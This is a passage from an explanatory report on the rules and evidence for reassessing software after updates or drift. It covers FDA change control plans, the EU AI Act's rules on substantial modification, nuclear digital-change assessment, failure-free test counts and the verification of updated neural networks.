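Nobody had told the Patriot's crews how many hours they could run the system before restarting it. Rules on learned components have to settle a similar point by naming the events after which someone must assess the system again. Current rules use four such triggers:

- an edit to the product, such as new code or new weights
- a change in its intended use
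- a change in its measured performance
- a departure from a plan that a regulator has approved

An edit is the easiest trigger to apply, because makers usually know when they have edited their own product. But a rule triggered only by edits misses drift, which happens without one. A change in use can also matter, even if the software stays the same. For example, if the owner of the tank let the warning model stop the pump by itself instead of advising the operator, the model's mistakes would have different consequences.

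Of the four triggers, only measured performance responds directly to drift. To use it, someone has to find out what the right answers were, which can take weeks in a hospital, and decide how large a fall in performance matters. The last trigger depends heavily on the quality of the plan, because a maker can follow a poor plan perfectly and still release a dangerous update.

Most regulators combine several triggers. The UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, tells makers in its guidance *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* to assess every update before releasing it. If the update is significant, they need the agreement of an approved body, an organisation that checks devices against the regulations. A change of intended purpose brings extra review, and if a device's performance drops, the maker has to restore it to an acceptable level.

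The MHRA gives bug fixes as an example of a minor change, and replacing a user's input with an automatic decision as an example of a significant one. The bug-fix example suits written code better than a learned component, because retraining a model to correct one mistake can cause others.

The maker usually judges first whether a change is significant. Taylor (2023), in *Euro Roundup*, describes EU guidance for medical devices approved under older rules. Under this guidance, the maker must justify any claim that a change is not significant, and show its reasoning to the authorities if they ask. As with the FDA's 2017 questions, regulators may therefore never see a mistaken judgement.

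### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for a change before making it. The US Congress added these plans to the law on medical devices in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA issued the current edition, with the same three parts, in August 2025:

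1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance that the changed device should reach.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the maker has chosen in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe.

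The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission. By December 2024, most of the submissions the agency had reviewed that included a plan were for devices that use machine learning.

Suppose a company sells a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model once a year on recent patients, using the same inputs. Each new version must reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a calibration slope between 0.90 and 1.10. The company will test it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, following the FDA's advice to use independent test data, generally from other sites.

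| Proposed version | AUROC | Calibration slope | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained after one year | 0.82 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Retrained after two years | 0.84 | 0.81 | No, it fails the calibration test |
| Retrained with nurses' notes as a new input | 0.86 | 1.00 | No, the plan does not include this change |

The version with nurses' notes has the best results, but it probably needs a new submission because the FDA has never reviewed the addition of notes. The second-year version ranks patients better than the first but estimates their risks less accurately. If the company released it anyway, the FDA would consider this a deviation from the plan. A deviation generally makes it illegal to sell the device across state lines, and the agency can ask a court to stop the sales or have the devices seized.

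The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the plan and, after an update, to describe what changed and how well the device now performs. This may help users who have learned to work around the old version's mistakes. But a nurse who learns only that the AUROC has risen to 0.82 doesn't know which patients the new version gets wrong.

### What the plan leaves out

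A plan does not give a maker general permission to improve a product. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each described specifically. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the 2025 edition of the guidance, the maker must be able to verify the changes and keep them within the device's intended use.

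These limits make the plan easier to review, but much depends on the pass marks. A plan that required only that overall accuracy not fall would have allowed the earlier update that corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones. The maker could add a limit on negative flips, or a separate pass mark for the most dangerous kind of error.

The plan also permits changes without requiring them. The FDA does not count skipping a planned change as a deviation. If the hospital's patients change and the model's predictions get worse, the maker may retrain the model under the plan, but the plan alone does not require it to. To address drift, a maker could add a commitment to measure performance every month and retrain the model if performance falls below a certain level.

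The guidance also covers devices that update automatically. A new version may start to affect patients before anyone has looked at it, so the protocol's tests have to catch every serious problem.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets makers describe future changes in their first assessment, but it does not create a separate approval for a change plan. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain purposes, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

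CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre on regulation, explains when the maker must repeat this assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if:

not planned in the first assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment and the technical documentation. This exemption would not cover a model whose learning took it beyond the limits in its risk assessment.

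CERRE tests the definition on a hypothetical system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. The employer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, and adds staff records and a feature that analyses videos. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear what happens if the employer only:

- retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups
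- changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor provides
- uses the system for every job it advertises

Changing the cut-off involves no new code or training data, but it could affect more applicants than the retraining. The answer also matters legally to the employer, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on the original maker's duties.

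CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, which allows a maker to reuse earlier tests in a new assessment if they cover aspects of the product that the modification has not affected. But retraining may affect any of a model's answers, so the maker may have to repeat most of the tests on the model itself.

Makers also need to know when a new version counts as being in use. They often give a small share of users an updated version and compare the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE explains that a trial inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests under rules that require a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

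artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition of substantial modification vague. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply it, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing them. CERRE suggests lists of changes that do and do not count, like those for medical devices.

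### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessments were running late. For the listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

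The amending law also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. Under European Union law, whether a system has a safety function now depends on the purpose its maker has chosen. A system intended solely for convenience or efficiency has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. The rules on substantial modification may therefore never apply to some learned components.

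The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and a model with no high-risk purpose has no conformity assessment to compare a new version with. Instead, under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which CERRE describes, a company that modifies a model may become the provider of the new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for very large-scale harm. The Act makes an exception for purely internal use, unless the model is essential to a service for others, affects people's rights or carries systemic risk. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

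### Road vehicles

Vehicle regulators have more experience with updates, because makers already send new software to cars on the road. UN Regulation 156 on software updates requires makers to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker has to go back to the authority.

A UN forum adopted a regulation specifically for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires a safety case and a safety management system, the maker's organised way of finding and controlling risks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries.

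GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel proposal for a UN global technical regulation, which would require computer simulations, track tests and real-road tests, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Monitoring and reporting could help detect drift. For example, if a city introduced a new kind of road marking and driverless cars began to misread it, reports from the road could show that the safety case no longer held, even though the software had not been updated.

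### Aircraft

Aviation authorities are more cautious about learning in use. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which continue to change. In Europe, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07), partly in response to the AI Act.

The proposal would rule out continuous learning in certified operations. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that developers would train a model offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. They would also have to choose measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service. EASA describes the ban as its position "at this stage", so it could later allow some learning in use.

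EASA had not finished its rules by autumn 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, which Halldale says would connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released draft technical guidance covering more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

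### Three changes under each set of rules

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a maker retrains a model on newer data and keeps the same design. In the second, nobody edits the software, but its inputs drift until its answers get worse. In the third, a supplier replaces a hosted model without telling the maker of the product that uses it.

Each row of the table applies only if its rules cover the product. The EU row describes the high-risk duties once they begin, and the aviation row describes EASA's proposals.

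| Rules | Retraining with the same design | Drift with no edit | Silent replacement of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, without a change plan | New submission if the effect on safety or effectiveness could be significant | No new submission | Same test as for retraining, once the maker finds out |
| FDA, with a change plan | No new submission if the plan covers the change and the new version passes | No new submission; the plan may allow retraining | Departs from the plan if nobody ran the required tests |
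| UK medical devices | Approved body must agree if the change is significant | Maker must restore acceptable performance | Maker should have assessed it first, but could not |
| EU AI Act | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No new assessment, but the maker must monitor the system | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| UN vehicle rules | Maker checks whether the update affects an approval | Monitoring may reveal it | Update rules apply, but the maker may learn of it only through monitoring |
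| EASA's proposals | Controlled and documented change process | Monitoring should reveal it | Breaks the controlled process |

All these regimes address retraining, although only some updates would lead to an outside review. They differ more on drift, which by itself leads to neither a new FDA submission nor a new EU assessment. The UK's duty to restore performance and the monitoring in the vehicle and aviation rules are better suited to drift, but only if the maker measures something that reveals it.

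The rules often formally cover silent replacement, but the product's maker cannot assess an update it doesn't know about. According to CERRE, the AI Act largely does not specify how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. However, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access needed to comply. The maker could use this agreement to require notice of every new version and time to test it.

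Without such an agreement, the maker could run a fixed set of test cases every day and look for changed answers. This might reveal a replacement within a day, but the new model would already be in use, and small differences could go undetected.

### Whether every update should need a full review

Makers have a good argument against reviewing every update in full. If a hospital model misses two emergencies a week that a corrected version would catch, a 13-week review would lead to 26 more missed emergencies. CERRE also warns that defining substantial modification too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series of papers that includes this warning, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the contents. The companies have an interest in lighter review, but delaying a correction still does harm.

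The argument is weaker when an update caused the problem, because the maker can often go back to the previous version, as OpenAI and Airbus both did. The argument is strongest when the fault was there from the start, or when drift has made every earlier version unsuitable.

Small changes can add up, which is why the FDA's 2017 guidance has makers compare each version with the last one the agency cleared. Suppose a hospital model detects 95 percent of emergencies, and the rules let each update lower that rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, the model might detect only 85 percent, although every update passed. If makers had to compare each update with the original instead, the rate could never fall below 94 percent.

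US law on change plans also fixes the version used for comparison. The FDA often clears a new device because it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the agency must compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

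A maker needs to compare each update with both the original and the latest version. Comparing it only with the original would miss some negative flips from the latest version, which users have adapted to.

CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification under the AI Act. Makers could then release urgent fixes quickly, but someone would still have to review the combined effect. CERRE acknowledges that the check would add to makers' work and does not propose how often it should happen. A regulator could require one after a set number of updates or a set time, whichever came first.

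Small changes can also add up across several products. In another of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences the anaesthetic doses that a second recommends, and it sets how readily a third raises the alarm on the ward afterwards. The third system's output then helps a fourth allocate beds.

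The risk score's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The maker had included this update in its change plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now indicates a different level of risk, and the alarm system may receive scores outside the range its own maker tested. Its alarms could get worse even though its software hasn't changed. Someone would have to test all four systems together to find this out before patients are at risk, and the AI Act does not make clear who must do this.

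## Evidence from development records, tests and past service

If the tank's owner can no longer argue that unchanged equipment rules out new kinds of accident, the owner needs evidence about the new software itself. That evidence can come from how engineers designed and built the software, from tests, and from the service record of earlier versions. Whoever tests the updated system has to decide how much evidence is enough.

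### The nuclear three-part assessment

US nuclear licensees already combine these sources in their qualitative assessments of digital changes. For the tank, a design feature might be a separate partition for the heater routine. The development record would include the requirements, reviews and test reports. The operating experience might come from other tanks with the same controller and software, since the NRC (2018) advises licensees to consider experience with the two together.

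In the NRC's example of how one factor can make up for another, a new device has little operating experience, but it is simple and easy to test, its makers have tested it thoroughly, and an analysis accounts for the states they did not test. Such trade-offs have limits. An earlier draft of the advice asked licensees to address all three factors as far as possible, and the NRC wanted the operating experience to come from applications with comparable performance requirements.

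The licensee must also write down its reasoning in enough detail for an independent third party to verify the conclusions (Hardesty, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2018, *Licensing process for upgrading I&C systems at nonpower production or utilization facilities*). This is useful, but there is no formula for combining the factors, so two competent engineers could read the same file and disagree. The NRC also notes that section 50.59 sets a threshold for regulatory review and does not determine whether a change is safe. Licensees are supposed to determine that through separate engineering evaluations before they apply the rule.

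### NEI's proposal to argue from design objectives

The 2018 advice does not cover replacing the controls for reactor shutdown and emergency equipment. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft known as NEI 20-07, proposes a more structured argument for these controls. A shared software failure needs a hidden defect in several channels and a condition that triggers it in all of them at about the same time. NEI derives its "safe design objectives" from this idea and from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. For example, engineers must be able to trace each software requirement back to what the plant needs, and must look for dangerous commands that could occur even when nothing has failed. The licensee then writes an assurance case, much like a safety case, to show that the software meets the objectives.

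In its August 2020 draft, NEI concluded from this argument that a software defect was sufficiently unlikely. By May 2021, it had strengthened the conclusion to reasonable assurance that the software contains no design defects that could lead to a shared failure. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with NEI's own admission that no combination of methods can guarantee that the requirements or the design are complete and correct.

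Nuclear Automation Engineering had already objected to the 2020 draft, pointing out that the nuclear industry has used rigorous development processes for digital safety systems since the 1970s. The NRC's commissioners accepted this as a reason to treat shared failures as unlikely, but not to stop considering them. The company also saw no evidence that following IEC 61508 makes defects significantly rarer than following the standards US plants already use.

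This objection is hard to answer because a development record describes what engineers did, and someone still has to infer how often the software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements, such as how quickly a team finds defects, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

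A later version, NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), relies less on the absence of defects. The licensee has to identify the credible sources of shared failure and show that each is prevented, mitigated or otherwise dealt with. The analysis draws on STPA, Leveson's method of examining each command for ways it could be dangerous. This would be a better starting point for the tank owner because it focuses on what the new software could do to this particular plant.

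### Why development records show less about learned components

NEI's objectives depend on requirements that are complete, unambiguous and detailed enough to check the software against. A learned component lacks these because it is built from training data instead of a detailed specification. The training examples give the right answers only for the readings they contain, and a reviewer cannot trace a weight of 1.2 in the tank's warning model to any requirement. Records can show that the examples came from the right sensors, that someone checked the labels and that nobody trained the model on the test data. But training usually starts from random weights, so a developer could follow the same good process twice and get two models that fail on different cases.

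Design features also lose some of their value as evidence when the software is a neural network. In *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues describe TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear plants made by their employer, AREVA. Its programs follow the same path through their instructions on every cycle, so an untested path is unlikely to cause a failure. Many neural networks also perform the same sequence of calculations on every input, which makes their timing and memory use predictable. But a fixed path gives no assurance about the numbers in those calculations, which determine whether the answer is right.

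Even for written code, the records have to cover updates as well as the original project. Enzinna and colleagues cite a figure of about 36 percent for the share of digital control system failures introduced during maintenance and updates after installation.

### How many failure-free tests are enough

Tests give more direct evidence, and a simple rule shows how many an engineer needs. A demand on the tank's software might be a rising level that should make it stop the pump. If the software fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of handling n demands in a row without a failure is:

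(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the chance of getting through 1,000 demands is 37 percent, so a clean run of that length would not be very impressive. The engineer wants a run so long that software this bad would probably not survive it. To have confidence C, the chance of surviving must be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

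n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and C = 99 percent, this is −4.6052 / −0.0010005, or 4,602.9, so the engineer needs 4,603 demands without a failure.

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands for 95 percent confidence | Demands for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Supporting a reliability claim ten times as strong takes about ten times as many demands. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its highest safety level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

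The 99 percent figure means that software with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass the test at most 1 percent of the time. The chance that software that has passed is good enough need not be 99 percent, because it also depends on how good the software was likely to be before the test.

The test can also reject good software. A version that fails only once in 10,000 demands, ten times better than required, has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands. The developer would then normally find and correct the fault, but the corrected program is a new version, and the successes before the failure cannot be counted as evidence for it.

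### What the rule assumes

The test demands must be representative, meaning that they occur in the same mix as in use. If half of the tank's real warnings come with steam but only a tenth of the test warnings do, a test run without failures could miss a serious weakness.

Test demands must also be independent, so that each one gives the software a new chance to fail. Suppose a tester replays 46 recorded warnings 100 times each and records 4,600 successes. If the program always gives the same output for the same warning, it has been tested on only 46 different demands. That is enough to rule out a failure probability of about 1 in 10, but not 1 in 1,000. Restarting the software before each demand can be just as misleading. A tester who did this with the Patriot battery would never have seen its clock error grow.

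Engineers are often unsure whether their tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) suggests replacing the model that assumes independence with a broader one and reporting a result that is guaranteed to be conservative. This is safer than ignoring the doubt, but the same tests will usually support a weaker claim.

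Finally, the system must stay the same throughout, because the formula uses one value of p for all n demands and an update can change p.

### New versions and weekly releases

Strictly, the count of test demands restarts at zero with each new version. For written code, an engineer can sometimes keep some of the earlier results. If change impact analysis shows that 4,000 of the 4,603 earlier demands never ran the edited lines, and the computer, compiler and timing are the same, those demands would give the same results, so the engineer can repeat only the other 603. None of the earlier results can be kept after a model is retrained, because every answer depends on the changed weights.

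A maker that releases a new version every week would have to run one demand every 131 seconds, day and night, to complete 4,603 before the next release. A target of 1 in 10,000 would require one every 13 seconds. A simulator or a file of recorded inputs could easily supply demands this fast, provided that the demands are realistic and somebody knows the right answers. Real operation usually could not supply them fast enough. A plant with one demand a day would need more than 12 years to reach 4,603, and the maker would have released over 650 more versions by then.

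Operating experience accumulates faster in a large fleet. A thousand identical plants with one demand a day each would reach 4,603 demands within five days, but all of them would already be running the new software. A staged release, which starts with a few plants, exposes fewer people but takes longer to build the same record.

Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the maker tests each week's version on 4,603 fresh demands, and every version has a failure probability of exactly 0.001. Each has a 1 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes during the year is about 41 percent. If developers instead reuse the same test cases and keep adjusting a model until it passes, the cases are no longer a fair sample of the demands it will meet, and the formula does not apply.

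### When an old version's record can count

Disregarding the previous version's record may seem wasteful when that version has worked well for years. Some regulators accept looser comparisons, such as the FDA's test of equivalence for new devices. French railway law requires a change to keep overall safety at least as good as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much confidence in a replacement the old system's record can support when engineers believe the replacement is better.

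They assume that both systems do the same job in the same surroundings, and that the tests of the new one are representative and independent. The assessor knows something about the old system's failure probability, and has confidence c that the new one's is no higher:

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

Bayesian inference, the usual way of combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, normally requires a probability for every possible value of the unknown quantity. Few assessors could justify so much detail about two systems at once. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and report the most pessimistic result. As the assessor specifies more beliefs, this result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a 2025 paper on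 the same method.

In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The table gives the new system's worst-case expected failure probability.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 90 percent sure it is no worse | 99 percent sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
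| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The old system's record helps a lot at first. A thousand tests bring the figure close to 1 in 1,000, even when the assessor has a 10 percent doubt. But no number of further tests will bring it below 1 in 1,000. The assessor's beliefs allow the old system to be exactly as good as the stated limit and the new one to be exactly as good as the old, and such a system could survive any finite number of tests.

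### How a small doubt limits the gain

To get below this floor, the assessor needs to know more about the old system. In another example, the assessor can give a probability for each possible value of the old system's failure probability, and the average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000.

| Failure-free tests | Worst case if certain the new system is no worse | Worst case if 90 percent sure |
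|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00065 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00024 |
| 100,000 | 0.000026 | 0.000114 |

The 10 percent doubt makes little difference at 1,000 tests but makes the result more than four times worse at 100,000. Further tests can never bring the figure below about 0.000086.

Littlewood and colleagues compare these results with the failure-free rule at 99 percent confidence. After 100,000 tests, an assessor with no doubts can claim 0.000026, which would require about 175,000 tests under the rule. The doubtful assessor can claim only 0.000114, which would require 40,394 tests under the rule, so the old record has not reduced the number of tests needed. The comparison is rough, because one method gives a worst-case average and the other a confidence limit, but it shows how quickly doubt can remove the benefit of the old record.

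Another way to remove the floor is to argue that the old system may have had no faults. If the assessor in the first example also gave this a 50 percent chance, 10,000 tests would bring the worst case down to 0.000037, even with the 10 percent doubt about the new version. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how best to justify such a figure. A 50 percent chance might be believable for a short program that engineers have analysed exhaustively, but not for a learned component that is known to make mistakes.

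Even if an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, starting from the old system's probabilities and updating them with the new system's test results can understate the risk. With the figures behind the second table, this method gives about 0.000009 after 100,000 tests, about a third of the worst case of 0.000026. The result is too low because the new system might be only middling where the old one might have been terrible, and a middling system is more likely to pass, so successful tests do less to rule it out.

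The value of c is hard to establish, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has stated one. They suggest that someone fixing a bug is more likely to improve a program than to make it worse, which would put c above 0.5. For a learned component, developers can compare both versions on the same cases. In the earlier example, the new model repaired 300 errors and introduced 200, which is strong evidence that its overall error rate is lower. An assessor could reasonably set c close to 1 despite the 200 new errors. The old model's record would then help to support a claim about how often the new model fails, but not about where it fails or how badly.

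The same mathematics applies when the software is unchanged but its surroundings change. The assessor then needs confidence that the new surroundings are no more demanding than the old. The Ariane engineers wrongly believed this. Drift weakens this confidence even for a frozen model, so a long record from before a change in patients or sensors may be weak evidence afterwards.

### A supplier's claim of billions of hours

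Suppliers often cite service records much longer than any test. Enzinna and colleagues report that TELEPERM XS components have run for billions of hours without a common-cause failure in software or hardware. AREVA had installed the platform in more than 60 reactor units over 20 years, and its main processing modules alone had run for 250 million hours.

For continuous operation, the failure-free rule can be applied to operating time. If the failure rate is constant, T hours without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3.0/T. For 250 million hours, the limit is about one module failure per 83 million hours.

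But a shared failure involves several modules at once. A plant with 20 modules accumulates 20 module-hours every hour, but only one hour in which they could all fail together. If 60 units had each run for the full 20 years, they would have accumulated 1,200 unit-years, and the limit would be 3.0/1,200, or one plant-wide failure per 400 unit-years. This is still a respectable record, but much less impressive than billions of hours sounds. The true exposure may be smaller, because AREVA installed the systems over those years.

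The record also combines different systems. It covers two versions of the processing module and ten reactor designs, and individual plants need application software for their own functions. The operating system repeats the same cycle with the same load whether or not there is an emergency, so Enzinna and colleagues reasonably argue that an emergency puts no more stress on it than normal operation does. If they are right, hours of normal operation are a fair test of the operating system.

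They do not use the record this way for application software, which contains the plant's own rules for when to act. Instead, they start from the reliability targets in IEC 61508 and adjust them by judgement. For example, they give a simple shutdown signal in a system at the highest safety level a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand. A software-only change will often be to the application software, so even an excellent record for the platform may provide little evidence about the change.

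NEI 20-07 relies on a similar record. NEI cites EPRI research on nine platforms certified to the second-highest level of IEC 61508, which had run for more than 1.6 billion hours with no evidence of a shared software failure. Nuclear Automation Engineering replies that many of the industries using the standard have less redundancy than nuclear plants. The systems in those industries also do different jobs, so the same defect is unlikely to be triggered in several of them at once. A plant with four identical channels monitoring the same process could be more vulnerable.

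The company also points out that a defect may stop a system from acting without anyone noticing until the plant needs that system. Hours in which nothing seemed to happen could therefore include some when the protection had already failed. To use such a record, the tank's owner would need to know how often the systems had to act, which software version each one was running, and how anyone would have noticed a failure.

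### Why clean tests do not rule out an unlisted accident

All these methods count failures, so someone has to recognise a failure when it occurs. Suppose the tank's engineers run 4,603 simulated fills and check each one for overflow and overheated liquid. If the simulator doesn't model the insulation catching fire, the new program could run the heater dry in every fill and still pass.

The tests also omit any demand that the engineers never thought of. Under a principle in NEI's draft, a system's remaining defects will not be triggered if the system meets only conditions that it has already met in tests and operation, and if engineers have corrected every defect those conditions revealed. A software change can take the plant outside those conditions, as the tank's programmer did by switching the heater on before the pump.

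The effect on the claim can be large. Suppose the supply line is empty on 1 of every 200 real fills, but never in the tests. The tests support a failure probability below 0.001 for the other 199. For fills with an empty line they support nothing, so the overall limit is:

0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.006

This is six times the figure on the test certificate, and all of the difference comes from a situation that nobody tested.

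Tests in real operation are better in this respect because surprises can occur in them. If observers would notice any kind of harm, a run without accidents puts an upper limit on the total probability of an accident, including kinds that nobody has listed. But it shows only that accidents are rare. If the new program starts a fire once in 100,000 fills, 4,603 fills have a 95 percent chance of passing without one, and a fleet that makes 100 fills a day would have a fire about every three years. An engineer who thinks of the empty supply line can find the problem with a single test.

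## Proofs, fixed limits and monitoring that can outlast an update

Because each new version resets the count of failure-free tests, makers who release frequent updates want evidence that stays valid from one version to the next, or at least a quick way to tell when it has lapsed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is the loss of its certification, not the computing time. The benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of stored weights.

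Engineers can try to prove something about the update, reuse part of the old safety case, set a limit that no version of the software can cross, or release the update in stages and watch what happens.

### Proving how far two networks can differ

It is hard to write down everything a neural network should do, but after an update the old version can serve as a specification. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study two ways in which a new network can match an old one. The networks are ε-equivalent if their numerical outputs differ by less than a chosen amount ε for every input x in a set X:

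|f_old(x) − f_new(x)| < ε

They are Top-1 equivalent if they choose the same answer for every input in X.

The tank's two-weight warning model shows why it helps to study the difference directly. Retraining raised its first weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and left the second at −0.5. Suppose the rate of rise is always between 0 and 2, and steam between 0 and 1. The old score then lies between −0.5 and 2.0, and the new one between −0.5 and 2.4. An engineer who knew only these two ranges would have to allow for a difference of up to 2.9. But if the engineer subtracts one formula from the other, the steam terms cancel:

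new score − old score = 0.2 × rate of rise ≤ 0.4

The model accepts a warning if its score is above 1, so the new version still rejects every warning that used to score below 0.6. It still accepts everything the old version accepted, because the update never lowers a score. Only warnings with old scores between 0.6 and 1 can switch from rejected to accepted. The two warnings that changed in the earlier example both had old scores of 0.90.

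A real network has many layers, so the method of Teuber and colleagues works layer by layer, simultaneously computing separate bounds for the old network, the new network and the difference between them. At some neurons it has to overestimate, which keeps the proof sound but loosens the bounds.

The method works best when the two networks have similar weights. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, with some of their weights removed, it was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. But the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

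Tracking differences does not help with Top-1 equivalence, which is often what a safety engineer most wants to know. Teuber and colleagues explain that this limit applies to the whole approach, not only to their tool. They propose a weaker property based on the network's confidence in its answers, and their tool proved it in more than four times as many cases as the general verifier. An engineer who relies on this property must also show that the network's confidence is trustworthy.

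An equivalence proof is useful for updates that should not change a model's answers, such as pruning a network to make it faster. But makers usually retrain a model to change some of its answers, and a new version that is proven equivalent to the old one makes the same mistakes.

### Keeping an update inside a safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, work out which weights are acceptable before any retraining begins. They look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible version meets a specification:

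average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every set of weights θ′ in T

Here φ scores how badly the model does on an example, and δ is the worst acceptable average. In their experiments φ is the error rate. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model on its first task.
2. Give each weight a range around its current value. Together, the ranges form a box.
3. For each example in a held-out sample, calculate the worst output that any weights in the box could produce.
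4. Widen the box, with a penalty that grows whenever the worst case breaks the limit δ.
5. Check the finished box against the real specification.
6. Retrain on new data by any method. After each step, move any weight that has left the box back to its nearest edge.

When several tasks come one after another, the method computes a box for each and keeps only the overlap. Training stops when no overlap is left.

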